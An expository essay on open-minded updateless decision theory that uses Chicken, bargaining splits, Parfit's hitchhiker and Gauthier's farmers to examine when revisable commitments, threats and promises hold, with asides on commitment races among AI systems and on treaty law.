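When every normal driver would dare her, *t* is 1 and the threshold is 1/10, as before. When only a tenth of them would, *t* is 0.1 and the threshold drops to 0.1/9.1, or about 1.1 per cent. Revising then does her little harm, because the other nine tenths still swerve, thinking she would never back down. She should therefore revise even if crazy drivers are rare.

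This arrangement lasts only while most drivers are mistaken about her. If *p* = 0.05, revising is best for Alice as long as fewer than about 47 per cent of normal drivers would dare her. If enough drivers learn that she revises and the share rises above that, her best policy is always to dare, and drivers who can predict her policy will notice the change and swerve. If *p* is above 1/10, revising remains best for her even when every normal driver takes advantage of it, so she has no such fallback.

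A closed-minded Alice can also suffer from mistakes. If drivers cannot tell which kind of agent she is, some will dare her because they wrongly believe she will revise. These drivers are crazy by Macé and colleagues' definition, because they dare after mispredicting her. A closed-minded agent that others mistake for an open-minded one therefore meets more crazy drivers and crashes with each of them.

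### Dagon's objection

Dagon, a commenter on the post, objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in the usual game of Chicken. Suppose Alice is confident, at odds of more than a thousand to one, that she is moving first against a rational driver. She should then commit to daring. If she can revoke the commitment and he commits in the meantime, she will be better off swerving, but worse off than if he had known she couldn't revoke it. The argument fails only if some drivers are irrational, which Dagon considers a huge change to the game. On this view, if Alice suspects there are such drivers, she can include them in her probabilities at the outset and choose the best policy once. She can allow for gaps in her model by being a little more cautious, so she never needs a special procedure for revising her policy.

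The reply was that the more aware agent's prior is the right one for judging value. When Alice swerves, she does what would have been best by the probabilities she should have had at the start. In effect, the Alice of time 0 defers to a later self who has thought of more. On this view, she will lose something to counterparts who exploit this, but she doesn't give up expected value in the sense that matters. She should also keep a catch-all for possibilities she hasn't thought of. But once a specific one occurs to her, she must still choose whether to judge her policy as she would have before she thought of it or as she would now.

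Much of this dispute comes from different assumptions about how common crazy drivers are. Dagon starts from the usual game, in which they are negligible. If the odds against meeting one are a thousand to one, always daring has an expected value of about −0.01, compared with −1 for swerving. But an open-minded Alice whose revised prior was that low would also keep daring, and a normal driver would foresee that. If her revised prior is right, the ability to revise doesn't make her worse off in the case Dagon describes.

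In Macé and colleagues' example, revision makes a difference only if Alice gives crazy drivers a probability above 1/10. They concede that such drivers may be quite unlikely in Chicken itself. They find it more plausible that an agent in a richer negotiation commits to a position and then discovers that its counterpart has committed to a different one, based on an idea of fairness the agent had never considered. Such a counterpart won't back down, even though it isn't crazy.

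Dagon has a stronger case if Alice's revised prior is likely to be too high. Suppose that one driver in a hundred is crazy but that Alice, once she has thought of them, settles on one in five. She swerves and gets −1, when always daring would have averaged −0.1. The opposite mistake loses her about as much. If one driver in five really is crazy, a closed-minded Alice averages −2, when she could have had −1 by swerving. So neither kind of agent is safer in general, and whether revising helps depends on how well the agent weighs new ideas. This is hard to do in a dare, because the revised prior is supposed to exclude the evidence of the car coming towards her, which is also what gave her the idea.

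Dagon also remarked that a "crazy" driver is interchangeable with a normal one who committed first. This seems right, but it weakens the objection, because where many agents hurry to commit, counterparts who have already done so may be common, and an agent that never revises will crash into many of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the original post on commitment races, concluded instead that agents would race to commit to influence one another's revised priors.

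### Finding out that the prior was wrong

New types of counterpart are one reason for an agent to revise its policy. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, an essay on updateless decision theory, gives another reason, which is that agents are still finding out which prior is the right one to use. It begins with a variation on counterfactual mugging in which Omega returns every week to ask for another $100, each time because of the same coin toss. An updateless agent's prior tells it to pay every time, so it keeps paying forever for the sake of a world in which the coin landed the other way.

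In another of the essay's examples, the prior assigns a 50% probability to "Lizard World", whose inhabitants reward agents for having a policy of *not* being updateless. If the rewards are large enough, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse to pay Omega. It will keep refusing no matter how strong the evidence that it is not in Lizard World, because it never updates on what it sees. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world, but a broad prior is likely to include possibilities as odd as this one, and an updateless agent may keep acting on them indefinitely.

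The essay's argument for changing the prior uses an imagined AI whose designers want it to act on the human prior. They have narrowed this prior down to two candidates, and they know the AI will be able to find out which is correct. If the AI treats the two as equally likely forever, the result may be a catastrophe, judged by the correct one. The designers would clearly want it to find out which is correct and then act on that one. The essay concludes that people are in the same position, since they don't know exactly which prior they ought to use either.

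In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the original proposal's three authors confirms that it allowed an agent to revise its prior either because it becomes aware of new possibilities or because it reflects on the principles by which it sets priors. Reflection gives a counterpart another way to defeat a threat. Suppose Alice has known about crazy drivers all along and gives them a probability of 0.05, so her threat holds. If her counterpart can persuade her that her method of setting priors is unsound and that a better one gives 0.2, she will switch to swerving.

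The essay also considers a rule it calls Eventual Learning, without fully endorsing it. The agent acts on a prior that takes in its past observations after a delay, so that it eventually treats each of them as a fact. The delay is meant to be long enough for an agent that meets Omega repeatedly, with a fresh coin each time, to learn to pay. Under this rule, an opponent who keeps defying the agent's threats could eventually teach it to give in. Suppose that Alice plays Chicken many times with the same driver, that both survive their crashes, and that she starts to swerve after *n* crashes. In each crash, he loses 9 more than he would by swerving. In each later round, he gains 1, because he gets 0 instead of −1. A normal driver therefore profits from imitating a crazy one if he expects more than 9*n* further rounds. If Alice learns slowly, her threat can survive a short series of encounters,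 but not necessarily a long one.

An agent that foresees this might prefer to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues think that an open-minded agent would want to do so only for one or more of three reasons. Keeping a fixed policy may take less computation. The agent may fear that staying open-minded will lead it to beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse. Or others may treat a closed-minded agent differently, for example because a fixed policy is easier for them to simulate and is therefore a more effective commitment.

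The last reason applies even to an agent whose revisions would never weaken its threats. Suppose Alice would give crazy drivers a probability of only 0.05 if she thought of them, so that she would always end up daring. The other driver would swerve if he could follow her reasoning, but if he can't, he may guess that she will back down, and then they crash. He wouldn't have to guess if she had a fixed rule that he could check.

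## Whether revisable commitments end the race to commit first

A fixed rule influences only counterparts who learn of it before settling on their own policies. Every agent therefore has a reason to fix its rule early, when it has done the least thinking. Kokotajlo (2019) warned in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could lead agents to make commitments that are disastrous for everyone. Open-minded revision might remove the danger, since an agent could then correct a hasty commitment, but Kokotajlo doubts that it does.

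### Why agents commit before they have thought

Kokotajlo considers agents that choose their acts entirely by the expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and will itself give in to any credible threat unless it fears for its reputation. He calls these agents both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does. Concern for reputation usually limits this, because even a coward won't give in if that invites more bullying. But sometimes the stakes are too high, or reputation matters too little, for that concern to stop the coward from giving in.

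"First" here refers to the order in which each agent learns about the others, not to clock time. An agent gives in to whatever commitments it knows of when it chooses. Just thinking about what a counterpart will do can reveal such a commitment, so an agent may prefer to stop thinking and commit. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns letting a pot of money grow, and each does best by grabbing it just before the other does. The agents would all be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner.

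In his example, two AI systems resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, so when they meet years later they go to war. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got. Suppose that Alice and a counterpart are dividing $10, that Alice has no use for more than $6, and that they get nothing if they disagree. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Alice $3.75 and her counterpart $6.25, which is 62.5 per cent of the most each could get. If Alice insists on her Nash share and her counterpart insists on his Kalai-Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to $11.25 and they both get nothing.

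An agent can foresee in general terms that it may be missing something like this. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that knows its picture of the world may be incomplete, though this agent has no counterparts to worry about. It values an act *a* at

ξ(*a*) · *v*\* + (1 − ξ(*a*)) · E(*a*),

where *v*\* is the value it puts on learning something unforeseeable, ξ(*a*) is the weight it gives to *a* leading to such a discovery, and E(*a*) is the expected value given its present beliefs. Suppose Alice expects $5 if she commits now. If she thinks for another day, she expects only $4.50 unless she discovers something, because some counterparts will commit in the meantime. If she gives a discovery a weight of 0.2, waiting is worthwhile only if *v*\* is above $7, which is more than she can use. So she commits at once. Even if she gave a discovery a weight of one half, *v*\* would have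 to be above $5.50.

Kokotajlo isn't certain that the race to commit first is a big problem. He thinks AI systems may be more exposed to it than people are, because they could make drastic commitments by altering their own code, and others would believe those commitments more easily.

### How revision could lower the cost of thinking

In her calculation, Alice assumed that once she committed, she could not use anything she discovered later. An open-minded Alice can commit to $5 today and keep thinking. If the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution occurs to her tomorrow, she asks what she should have committed to at time 0, had she known that some counterparts insist on that solution. A protocol that delays when every commitment becomes binding has a similar aim, but others have to adopt it too, whereas Alice can become open-minded on her own.

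Macé and colleagues explained in the comments on their proposal that they meant it to address the race to commit first. They worry that agents will commit based on "dumb" priors because further thought seems dangerous. An agent that expects to judge its policy by a better-informed prior has less reason to stop thinking.

### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo replied that the race would start again. Even if every agent follows the policy that would have been best under its revised prior, that prior still changes whenever the agent discovers a strategy its counterparts might use. A counterpart can therefore change it by doing something the agent had never imagined. Some agents will realize this and commit to bizarre strategies that punish anyone who resists them. When the others learn of these strategies, they will give them substantial probability in their revised priors, conclude that they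 should have committed to complying, and comply. Each agent then wants to be the one that surprises the others, and to do it early.

He acknowledged that a revised prior may be harder to influence than ordinary beliefs. If an agent has already considered a kind of conduct, seeing it changes only the agent's beliefs about its situation, not its revised prior. He wanted to see how much of the problem this removed, and expected some to remain.

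Kokotajlo also doubted that an agent can separate what it has observed from what it has worked out by reasoning, which it must do to reconstruct a prior. Macé and colleagues acknowledged that if an agent first thinks of a mathematical claim when it learns the proof, nobody knows what probability it should have given the claim beforehand. They regarded this as a problem for every decision theory that needs such probabilities.

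They answered the main objection by saying that others gain only by making the agent aware of something it would have wanted to consider at the outset. Kokotajlo asked how this was better than ordinary exploitability. When someone threatens you because they have found out that you give in to threats, Kokotajlo argued, you could equally say that you would have wanted to give in if you had known from the beginning that the threat was coming. They replied that they meant awareness that such a counterpart was *possible*, not certainty of meeting one, and asked whether Kokotajlo thought an agent should refuse to swerve however common crazy drivers were.

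### A real commitment and a staged one

Each side is partly right, as the division of $10 shows. Alice has committed to taking no less than $5 and has never thought of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Her counterpart demands $6.25 and explains why. He may be *bound*, meaning he settled on this demand long ago and will keep to it whatever her policy is, or normal, meaning he predicts her policy and responds to it. Let *p* be her revised prior probability that he is bound. If she refuses such demands, a normal counterpart settles for $5 and a bound one leaves her with nothing, so she averages 5(1 − *p*). If she accepts them, both types demand $6.25 and she gets $3.75. She should therefore accept if *p* is above one quarter.

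Suppose *p* is 0.4, so she accepts. If the commitment is real, she gets $3.75 and he gets $6.25, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have deadlocked with him. If he is a normal counterpart faking the commitment, she loses $1.25 that she would have kept by refusing. On average, revising gains her 0.4 × 3.75 − 0.6 × 1.25, or $0.75.

Macé and colleagues are right that the impostor gets no more from Alice than he would have if she had always known about bound counterparts. Kokotajlo is right that she loses money to someone who provoked her revision for that purpose. As in Chicken, this still differs from ordinary exploitability because an impostor has to find a demand whose sincere adherents Alice would judge to be fairly common.

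However, he can choose what to show her. The defence of revisable commitments is based on what a fully aware Alice would have wanted, but one revelation makes her only slightly more aware. He will tell her about people who never accept less than $6.25, and keep quiet about anything that would make her hold out for $5. He can also search for the idea she is most likely to overrate. If she has a 5 per cent chance of overrating any given idea, and he can pick from twenty unrelated ones, the chance that she would overrate at least one is about 64 per cent.

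### Who gains by committing early

An impostor need not hurry, since he can make up his demand when he meets Alice. The race returns if she learns to tell impostors from bound counterparts and gives way only to the latter. A normal counterpart then gets $5 from her and a bound one gets $6.25, so he has a reason to bind himself before they meet. If a share *s* of the people he will deal with would give way, binding himself is worth $6.25*s* to him, which is more than $5 only if *s* is above 0.8. Kokotajlo made a similar point when discussing his original post. The incentive to commit aggressively is very strong for an agent that expects to meet bullies and cowards like those he described, but it reverses if enough of the others have some defence against exploitation.

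*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from 2025, argues that a blindly committed agent has no power in acausal trade, which is bargaining between parties who never communicate but can reason about each other. Such an agent is either as stupid as a rock or the creation of someone more intelligent who has already committed, with whom the others then bargain. This suggests that Alice should include in *p* only the counterparts who would have bound themselves whatever her policy was. Someone who binds himself because he expects her to give way is responding to her policy, so she should count him with the normal ones. But the post also accepts that everyone knows the advantage of committing before reading the others' commitments, which protects an agent from threats at the risk of a race. Alice will therefore meet some people who bound themselves without knowing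 anything about her, and she can't treat them as having responded to her policy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about decision theory for AI since the 2000s, proposed removing the reward for going first. Suppose someone demands $6 out of $10 from an agent that thinks $5 is fair. The agent would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand would bring in slightly less than $5 on average, and committing to it earlier would not help the person making it. Under this rule, Alice would accept the demand for $6.25 slightly less than four times in five.

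| Alice's policy when he demands $6.25 | Her result with a normal counterpart | Her average with a bound counterpart | Her overall average if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | $5.00 | $0 | $3.00 |
| Accept | $3.75 | $3.75 | $3.75 |
| Accept just under 4 times in 5 | $5.00 | about $3.00 | about $4.20 |

The mixed policy is better for Alice than refusing if any counterparts are bound, and better than accepting if *p* is below 0.625. An open-minded Alice who thought of it would therefore adopt it over a wide range of revised priors, and impostors would gain nothing by staging a commitment. She has to choose at random in a way nobody can predict, and she loses about a fifth of her deals with bound counterparts.

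This policy's weakness is that it starts from Alice's own view of what is fair. If her counterpart sincerely believes that her fair share is $3.75 and follows the same policy, he will agree to her demand for $5 slightly less than three times in four. Their talks will fail between a fifth and a quarter of the time, depending on whose terms they are considering, which is much better than certain deadlock.

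But he could go further and punish her according to how far her idea of fairness is from his, so that her best response is to adopt his. One commenter who raised this possibility said the reasoning behind Yudkowsky's policy supports this policy equally well. Yudkowsky doesn't expect sufficiently intelligent agents to play in a way that rewards whoever thinks one level further, but he accepts that there is a structural problem here that he doesn't know how to solve. Wei Dai, who has worked on it on and off since 2009, said he could not turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory.

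### Learning against strategic advantage

Martín Soto, who had worked on the problem with Abram Demski, argued in 2024 that no agent can escape it entirely. An agent that lets its acts depend on a piece of information may gain by fitting them to the facts, but it may also lose, because anyone who can predict the dependence can exploit it. This applies to every piece of information, including the conclusions the agent reaches by thinking.

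He illustrates this with counterfactual mugging, replacing Omega's coin with the question of whether the trillionth digit of π is odd or even. As with the coin, an agent that lets its choice depend on the answer will refuse to pay once it knows the digit, so it has a reason not to find out. But knowing the digit might be useful elsewhere. If the agent knew that the digit would matter only in a quiz show, it could decide in advance to calculate it during the show and forget it afterwards. Usually, though, an agent can't foresee where a piece of information will help and where it will do harm.

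Soto argues that an agent that learned everything first and then decided what to use could still be exploited, because that decision would itself depend on what the agent had learned. If it didn't, the agent would just be updateless, and the information would be of no use to it.

He sees open-minded updatelessness as working within this trade-off, as a way to explore which partial commitments look beneficial given what we now know about game theory. Others in the discussion think it may offer more. Alice's options fit his description. No policy in the table gets her both $5 from normal counterparts and $3.75 from bound ones. To get both, she would have to tell the two apart, which would give normal counterparts a reason to bind themselves.

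One defender of the proposal replied that an agent with specific reasons to think its open-mindedness harmful can take them into account, and its own rule may then require it to stop being open-minded. Without such reasons, the defender argued, it would be arbitrary to expect harm. That conclusion seems hasty, because Alice may know that her counterparts choose what to reveal to her. Even if she doesn't know what they will choose, this already gives her a reason for caution.

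Yudkowsky objected to the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information. Such an agent responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so information cannot harm it unless some perverse agent punishes it for knowing, even though doing so also hurts the punisher. Soto agreed that an updateless agent has no need to avoid learning. He had been describing how it chooses in advance whether to let its actions *depend* on what it learns. Different priors lead to different choices, so two updateless agents can still commit to incompatible policies.

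Yudkowsky's argument works when an agent learns something it had already conceived of as possible. At time 0, Alice can decide how she would respond to seeing the other driver dare, and she can always choose to ignore it. But her past self had no wishes about the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, because she had never thought of it. Closed-minded Alice ignores the idea, so it can't hurt her bargaining position, but she deadlocks with anyone committed to it. Open-minded Alice has to work out what her past self would have wanted, and a counterpart can influence her conclusion.

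Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would remove the problem. A Go player that improves can beat humans more easily, but not a copy of itself. Likewise, as agents get better at finding ways to cooperate, their counterparts get better at finding ways to take a little more. He thought it less likely than not that most superintelligent AI systems would coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

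### Relying on an agent that is still choosing its prior

Demski (*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, 2024) thinks an agent should accept some of this risk and keep learning for as long as it is unsure which prior is right. An imagined critic in the essay objects that an updateless agent gives up value in its actual situation only when its prior gives it a good reason, so learning means ignoring good reasons. Demski answers that such a reason is good only if the prior is good. The critic also warns that an agent that updates will want to make itself updateless. Demski replies that he knows of no proof that an updateless agent would want to stay as it is. An agent with a broad prior full of nonsense might well want to change.

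In the comments on Demski's essay, Soto said that an agent that updates can be exploited by others, while one that doesn't is stuck with its mistakes forever. Demski answered that an agent could update in some cases and not in others. The essay includes a toy example of such a mix, in which an agent with $500 expects Omega to ask for $100 up to five times over the same coin toss. For each payment the agent's policy is to make, it would get $10,000 if the coin had landed the other way. If the agent treats the two outcomes as parties to a bargain and maximises the product of its final wealth in each, it should agree to pay twice. The product is then 20,500 × 300, or 6.15 million, compared with 6.10 million for three payments and zero for five. Soto replied that the agent still has to choose between updating and not updating for each payment.

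A counterpart who relies on such an agent can't safely predict its next act from its record. After two payments, the agent looks as if it always pays, but it refuses the third time. To predict the refusal, the counterpart needs to know the principle by which the agent weighs the two outcomes.

The counterpart may also need to know where the agent's search for the right prior will end. Demski believes a standard makes some priors better than others, although he does not think it exists independently of those who apply it. If the counterpart and the agent share that standard, the counterpart can ask whether the agent's commitment would still be the best policy under the prior he thinks is right. If it would, further learning should eventually support it, though the agent might abandon it for a while first. If the commitment depends on an error, the counterpart should expect it to lapse at some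 point, even if the agent is sincere about it now. If they have no standard in common, he has to guess what the agent will conclude about a question on which philosophers still disagree.

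## Promises made by an agent that revises its policy

When a promise works, the counterpart lends the money or ships the goods, and the agent then has to pay. A successful threat leaves the agent with nothing to do, because the counterpart refrains. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) observes that an agent loses something when its promise succeeds or its threat fails, and he concludes that agents should take more care over the size of their promises than of their threats. An agent can usually make a larger threat than necessary without loss, since the counterpart complies, but if it promises more than necessary, it has to hand over the excess.

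The same difference makes promises vulnerable to awareness growth. In Chicken, a normal driver who expects Alice to dare will swerve, and Alice never thinks of the crazy type. A borrower with ten years to repay has all that time to think of something new after the lender has handed over the money. Discoveries can undo a standing threat too, since Alice might think of crazy drivers while out walking. But if nobody finds out, drivers will keep swerving. A threat can therefore keep working after the agent has privately given it up, whereas an abandoned promise fails when it falls due.

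A driver who dares Alice hopes that she will think of something new, whereas a lender hopes that the borrower won't. The borrower is the one tempted to find or invent a reason to revise.

### Gauthier on keeping one's word

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier asks whether a rational agent would keep a promise once it had got what it wanted. He adapts an example from Hume. Two farmers do better by harvesting together than alone, and one farmer's crops ripen first. That farmer is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so he has no reputation to protect, and he cares nothing for his neighbour. Once the neighbour has helped him, he would only lose by returning the help. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, so they both harvest alone.

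Gauthier assumes that the farmer is a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance will do. But nobody can sincerely assure someone that he will do something he expects to have sufficient reason not to do. So a farmer who judges every act by its consequences cannot give the assurance. Gauthier's solution is to judge ways of deliberating by their whole effect on how the agent's life goes, including the offers they make possible. A farmer who deliberates in a way that leads him to keep his word gets his neighbour's help. On this view, keeping his word is rational even though he would gain by breaking it when the time comes.

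Some promises are still foolish, as when someone promises to meet an acquaintance whatever happens, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. Gauthier thinks it is rational to break this promise if doing so causes only minor inconvenience. He considers a rule under which an agent keeps only those promises that it was rational to make, but finds it too lax. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something that he should have known the owner would sell for $50. Under this rule, the buyer could take the object and refuse to pay, because he should have offered less. No owner who knew that he reasoned like this would deal with him.

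Gauthier's test is whether keeping the promise leaves the agent better off than if it had made no promise. The promise to pay $100 passes if the object is worth more than that to the buyer, but the unconditional promise to meet fails.

An open-minded agent also has to pay the $100, but for a different reason. Suppose the buyer offered $100 before it occurred to him that he could open with a low bid. He now realizes that his best policy at time 0 would have been to offer $50. But under the rule that Macé and colleagues propose, he can switch only to policies that fit what he has already done, including his offer of $100. Paying is the best of those policies, since an owner who foresaw that he would not pay would have kept the object.

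Threats normally fail Gauthier's test. In his example, a farmer threatens to let a shared lane fall into disrepair if his neighbour stops helping to maintain it. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer without a usable lane. Had he never made the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers to losing it. According to Gauthier, threats differ from promises because an agent that has to carry out a threat has learned that making it was a mistake, whereas a promise has normally done what it was meant to do by the time the agent has to keep it.

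By this test, Alice should swerve whenever a driver dares her, no matter how rare crazy drivers are, because crashing is worse for her than never having committed. An updateless Alice doesn't treat the failure of her threat as a reason to drop it, because she allowed for failure when she chose her policy.

Gauthier narrows this gap by considering policies as well as single threats. An agent with a general policy of making threats may rationally carry out one that has failed, if the policy as a whole still leaves it better off than having no such policy. In Chicken, Alice could rationally crash after winning more than nine games by being known to dare, because each win gained her 1 and crashing leaves her 9 worse off than swerving. The exception is what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, which would lose the agent more if carried out than the policy could ever gain. He had earlier defended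 such threats, but he withdraws that defence in this essay.

*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) describes a case that shows what is at stake in this retreat. Two people who can read each other's intentions live on a desert island. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. In a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat and die, because the disposition had been worth acquiring, but later revised his view. An updateless agent that had judged the risk worth taking at time 0 would still ignore the threat.

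Gauthier accepts that an agent may have good reason to change its mind about a promise, for instance because the situation differs from what it expected or because its values have changed. He defers these cases, which include every case in which the agent thinks of something new.

### The hitchhiker and the driver who rescues everyone

Decision theorists often discuss promises using an example called Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds Alice dying in the desert with no money on her. He will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive. He predicts perfectly, but he can't make her pay once they are there. Macé and colleagues don't discuss this example, but the calculations here apply their rule to it, assuming that her life is worth 100 to her and the payment costs her 1.

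At first, Alice knows only of normal drivers, who rescue her if and only if she will pay. A policy of paying gets her 99, and a policy of refusing gets her 0, because the driver leaves her behind. She therefore adopts the policy of paying, and he drives her to the city. On the way to the cash machine, it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers would rescue anyone, whether or not they expected to be paid. Let *p* be the revised prior probability that she gives to this type, and suppose that she can't tell which type she has met. Paying still gets her 99 with either driver. Refusing gets her 100 from the unconditional rescuer and 0 from the normal driver, so it is worth 100*p*. She should default only if

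100*p* > 99, or *p* > 0.99.

In Chicken, by contrast, she abandons her threat when *p* exceeds 1/10. The new type ignores her policy in both examples, whether it is a crazy driver or an unconditional rescuer, but the thresholds differ because the stakes do. In Chicken, keeping her threat risks a crash to avoid a small loss, so revising is the cautious choice. In the desert, keeping her promise costs 1, while breaking it risks her life if the driver is normal. If rescue is worth *b* to her and payment costs *k*, she defaults only when *p* is above 1 − *k*/*b*.

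| Cost of the payment (rescue worth 100) | Value of paying | Revised prior above which Alice defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.10 |

If she has promised to pay 90, that promise is as easy to overturn as her threat in Chicken. So a driver who charges nearly everything the rescue is worth gives her little reason to keep her word if she thinks of kinder drivers.

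The threshold also depends on what she discovers. Suppose she thinks instead of drivers who despise payment and rescue only people who would refuse to pay. If she gives them a probability of *r*, paying is worth 99(1 − *r*) and refusing is worth 100*r*, so she should default if *r* is above about 0.497. This threshold is much lower than the one for the other discovery because these drivers would leave her to die if she were willing to pay.

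Alice may also be able to tell the drivers apart. Suppose that half of all drivers are unconditional rescuers, who all wear a charity's badge. If no normal driver wears one, she can refuse to pay anyone with a badge and lose nothing, since normal drivers still expect her to pay them. But if a share *e* of normal drivers wear the badge too, those drivers will foresee that she won't pay and leave her in the desert. She then gains 0.5 × 1 and loses 0.5 × *e* × 99 by refusing badge-wearers, so refusing is worthwhile only if *e* is below 1/99, which means the badge must make her more than 99 per cent sure that the driver would have rescued her anyway. The rescue itself isn't evidence that he is an unconditional rescuer, because a normal driver would also have rescued her if her policy was to pay.

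### Which discoveries release a promisor

A discovery releases an open-minded promisor only if it would have changed the promisor's policy at time 0. Suppose Alice arrives at the bank and notices a back door, having never thought of slipping away. She still pays, because if her policy had been to use back doors, the driver would have predicted this and left her in the desert. She also pays if she thinks of a new use for the money and now values it at 5 instead of 1. Her policy of paying is then worth 95, while a policy of refusing would still have got her nothing. Both discoveries make paying less attractive, but neither gives her a reason to wish she had adopted a different policy.

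A discovery can release her from her promise if it shows that the bargain was bad. Suppose she learns that paying would subject her to something she considers worse than dying in the desert. If she had thought of this at time 0, she would have made an exception for it, even knowing that a driver who foresaw the exception would leave her behind.

Some promises fall between these extremes because they were worth making but turn out badly for the agent. In Gauthier's example, the farmer gets 5 by harvesting alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he gets 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which averages 6.4, so he would like to promise his help. The neighbour gets 10 if they help each other, 9 if he harvests alone, and 0 if he helps and gets no help in return. If the farmer promises to help only when he is lucky, the neighbour can expect just 8, so he declines. The farmer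 has to promise unconditionally or harvest alone.

If Gauthier's test is applied to this promise alone, an unlucky farmer should break it, because keeping it leaves him with 0 instead of 5. The farmer knows this in advance, so he can't sincerely make the promise and loses the chance of 6.4. Gauthier's remedy is again to make the promise part of a general policy. An updateless farmer can make the promise sincerely because he took the possible bad luck into account when he chose his policy. If he is unlucky, he still helps and ends up with 0.

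Suppose that neither farmer had ever thought of the bad luck. When it strikes, the open-minded farmer gives it a revised prior probability of *b* and asks what he should have promised, assuming that his neighbour would have given it the same probability. An unconditional promise would have been worth 8(1 − *b*) to him, so it would have beaten harvesting alone if *b* was below 0.375. But he would have preferred a promise with an exception for bad luck, which the neighbour would have accepted only if 10(1 − *b*) was more than 9, meaning *b* was below 0.1.

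| Revised prior on the bad luck | What the farmer should have promised | What he does when it strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Help, except in this case | Withholds his help |
| Between 0.1 and 0.375 | Help in every case | Helps and ends up with 0 |
| Above 0.375 | Nothing | Withholds his help |

A very unlikely misfortune releases the farmer when a more likely one does not, because his neighbour would have agreed to an exception that would rarely matter. For misfortunes in the middle range, the neighbour would have refused to help on those terms, so the farmer could get his help only by accepting the risk himself. A counterpart who wants to know whether a discovery would release the agent should therefore ask whether he, the counterpart, would have accepted the exception if somebody had proposed it at the start.

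### How long a counterpart can rely on the promise

The driver in the desert can predict everything Alice will think of. An ordinary counterpart can only estimate how likely the agent is to make a discovery that releases it, and the longer he has to wait, the more likely this becomes. The following calculation uses invented figures to show how quickly the risk adds up. Suppose the agent has a 5 per cent chance in each period of making such a discovery. For instance, it might think of something relevant in one period out of four, and one in five of those ideas might release it. The counterpart gains 2 if the agent performs and loses 1 if it does not. Over *n* periods, the promise survives with probability 0.95 to the power *n*. Relying on it is worth

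2 × 0.95ⁿ − (1 − 0.95ⁿ) = 3 × 0.95ⁿ − 1,

which is positive as long as the promise has more than one chance in three of surviving.

| Periods until performance | Chance that the promise survives | Value of relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.85 |
| 10 | 60% | 0.80 |
| 21 | 34% | 0.02 |
| 22 | 32% | −0.03 |
| 40 | 13% | −0.61 |

The counterpart should therefore rely on promises of up to 21 periods and turn down longer ones. If the chance of a discovery that releases the agent fell to 1 per cent, he could rely on promises of up to 109 periods. He could also rely on longer promises if discoveries became rarer as the agent ran out of relevant things to think of, as they do in Schipper's model of repeated play.

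On the other hand, the counterpart usually can't see what the agent has thought of, so the agent may claim a discovery it hasn't made, or exaggerate the prior it now gives to a real one. If false claims doubled the risk to 10 per cent per period, the counterpart could rely on promises of no more than 10 periods. Schelling notes that when people can't observe whether someone has kept an agreement, they may have to base it on something they can observe, for example by paying a salesman for his sales instead of his effort. The counterpart could likewise insist that only events he can check will excuse the agent.

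He can also ask for the promise in parts. Schelling imagines two parties who each agree to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Each is tempted to cheat once the other has paid, but if they pay in small installments, neither ever risks more than one installment. The same method shortens the time during which a discovery can hurt the counterpart. Suppose he divides the 40-period promise above into eight consecutive promises of 5 periods, each with an eighth of the gain and an eighth of the loss, and stops when the agent first defaults. Relying on the agent is then worth about 0.64 to him, compared with −0.61 for the single long promise. This works only if he can divide what he contributes, so it can help a lender, who can pay out a loan in stages, but not the driver, who has to rescue Alice all at once.

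### Promises overtaken by events in ethics and treaty law

Moral and legal writers have long faced a similar problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roman jurists such as Cicero and Gaius recognized a specific duty to keep promises, and formalized it by a set exchange of question and answer. In *De Officiis*, Cicero excuses a man from a promise to appear as someone's advocate if the advocate's son falls gravely ill. An open-minded agent would probably excuse him too, since few clients would have refused to allow for so rare an emergency. But Cicero weighs the harm to the advocate against the good to the client, while the open-minded agent gives the client's loss no weight of its own and considers the client only because he might have refused the promise at time 0.

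Article 62 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, allows a state to leave a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations the parties still have to perform. A state can't use a change as grounds for leaving if it caused that change by breaking its own obligations to the other parties.

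The condition about consent resembles the open-minded agent's test, since both depend on what the parties relied on when they committed themselves. The condition about transformed obligations is an additional requirement. Under the open-minded test, the idea of unconditional rescuers could release Alice even though her payment was still 1, if she gave them a high enough prior. Article 62 would not release her, because nothing in the world has changed.

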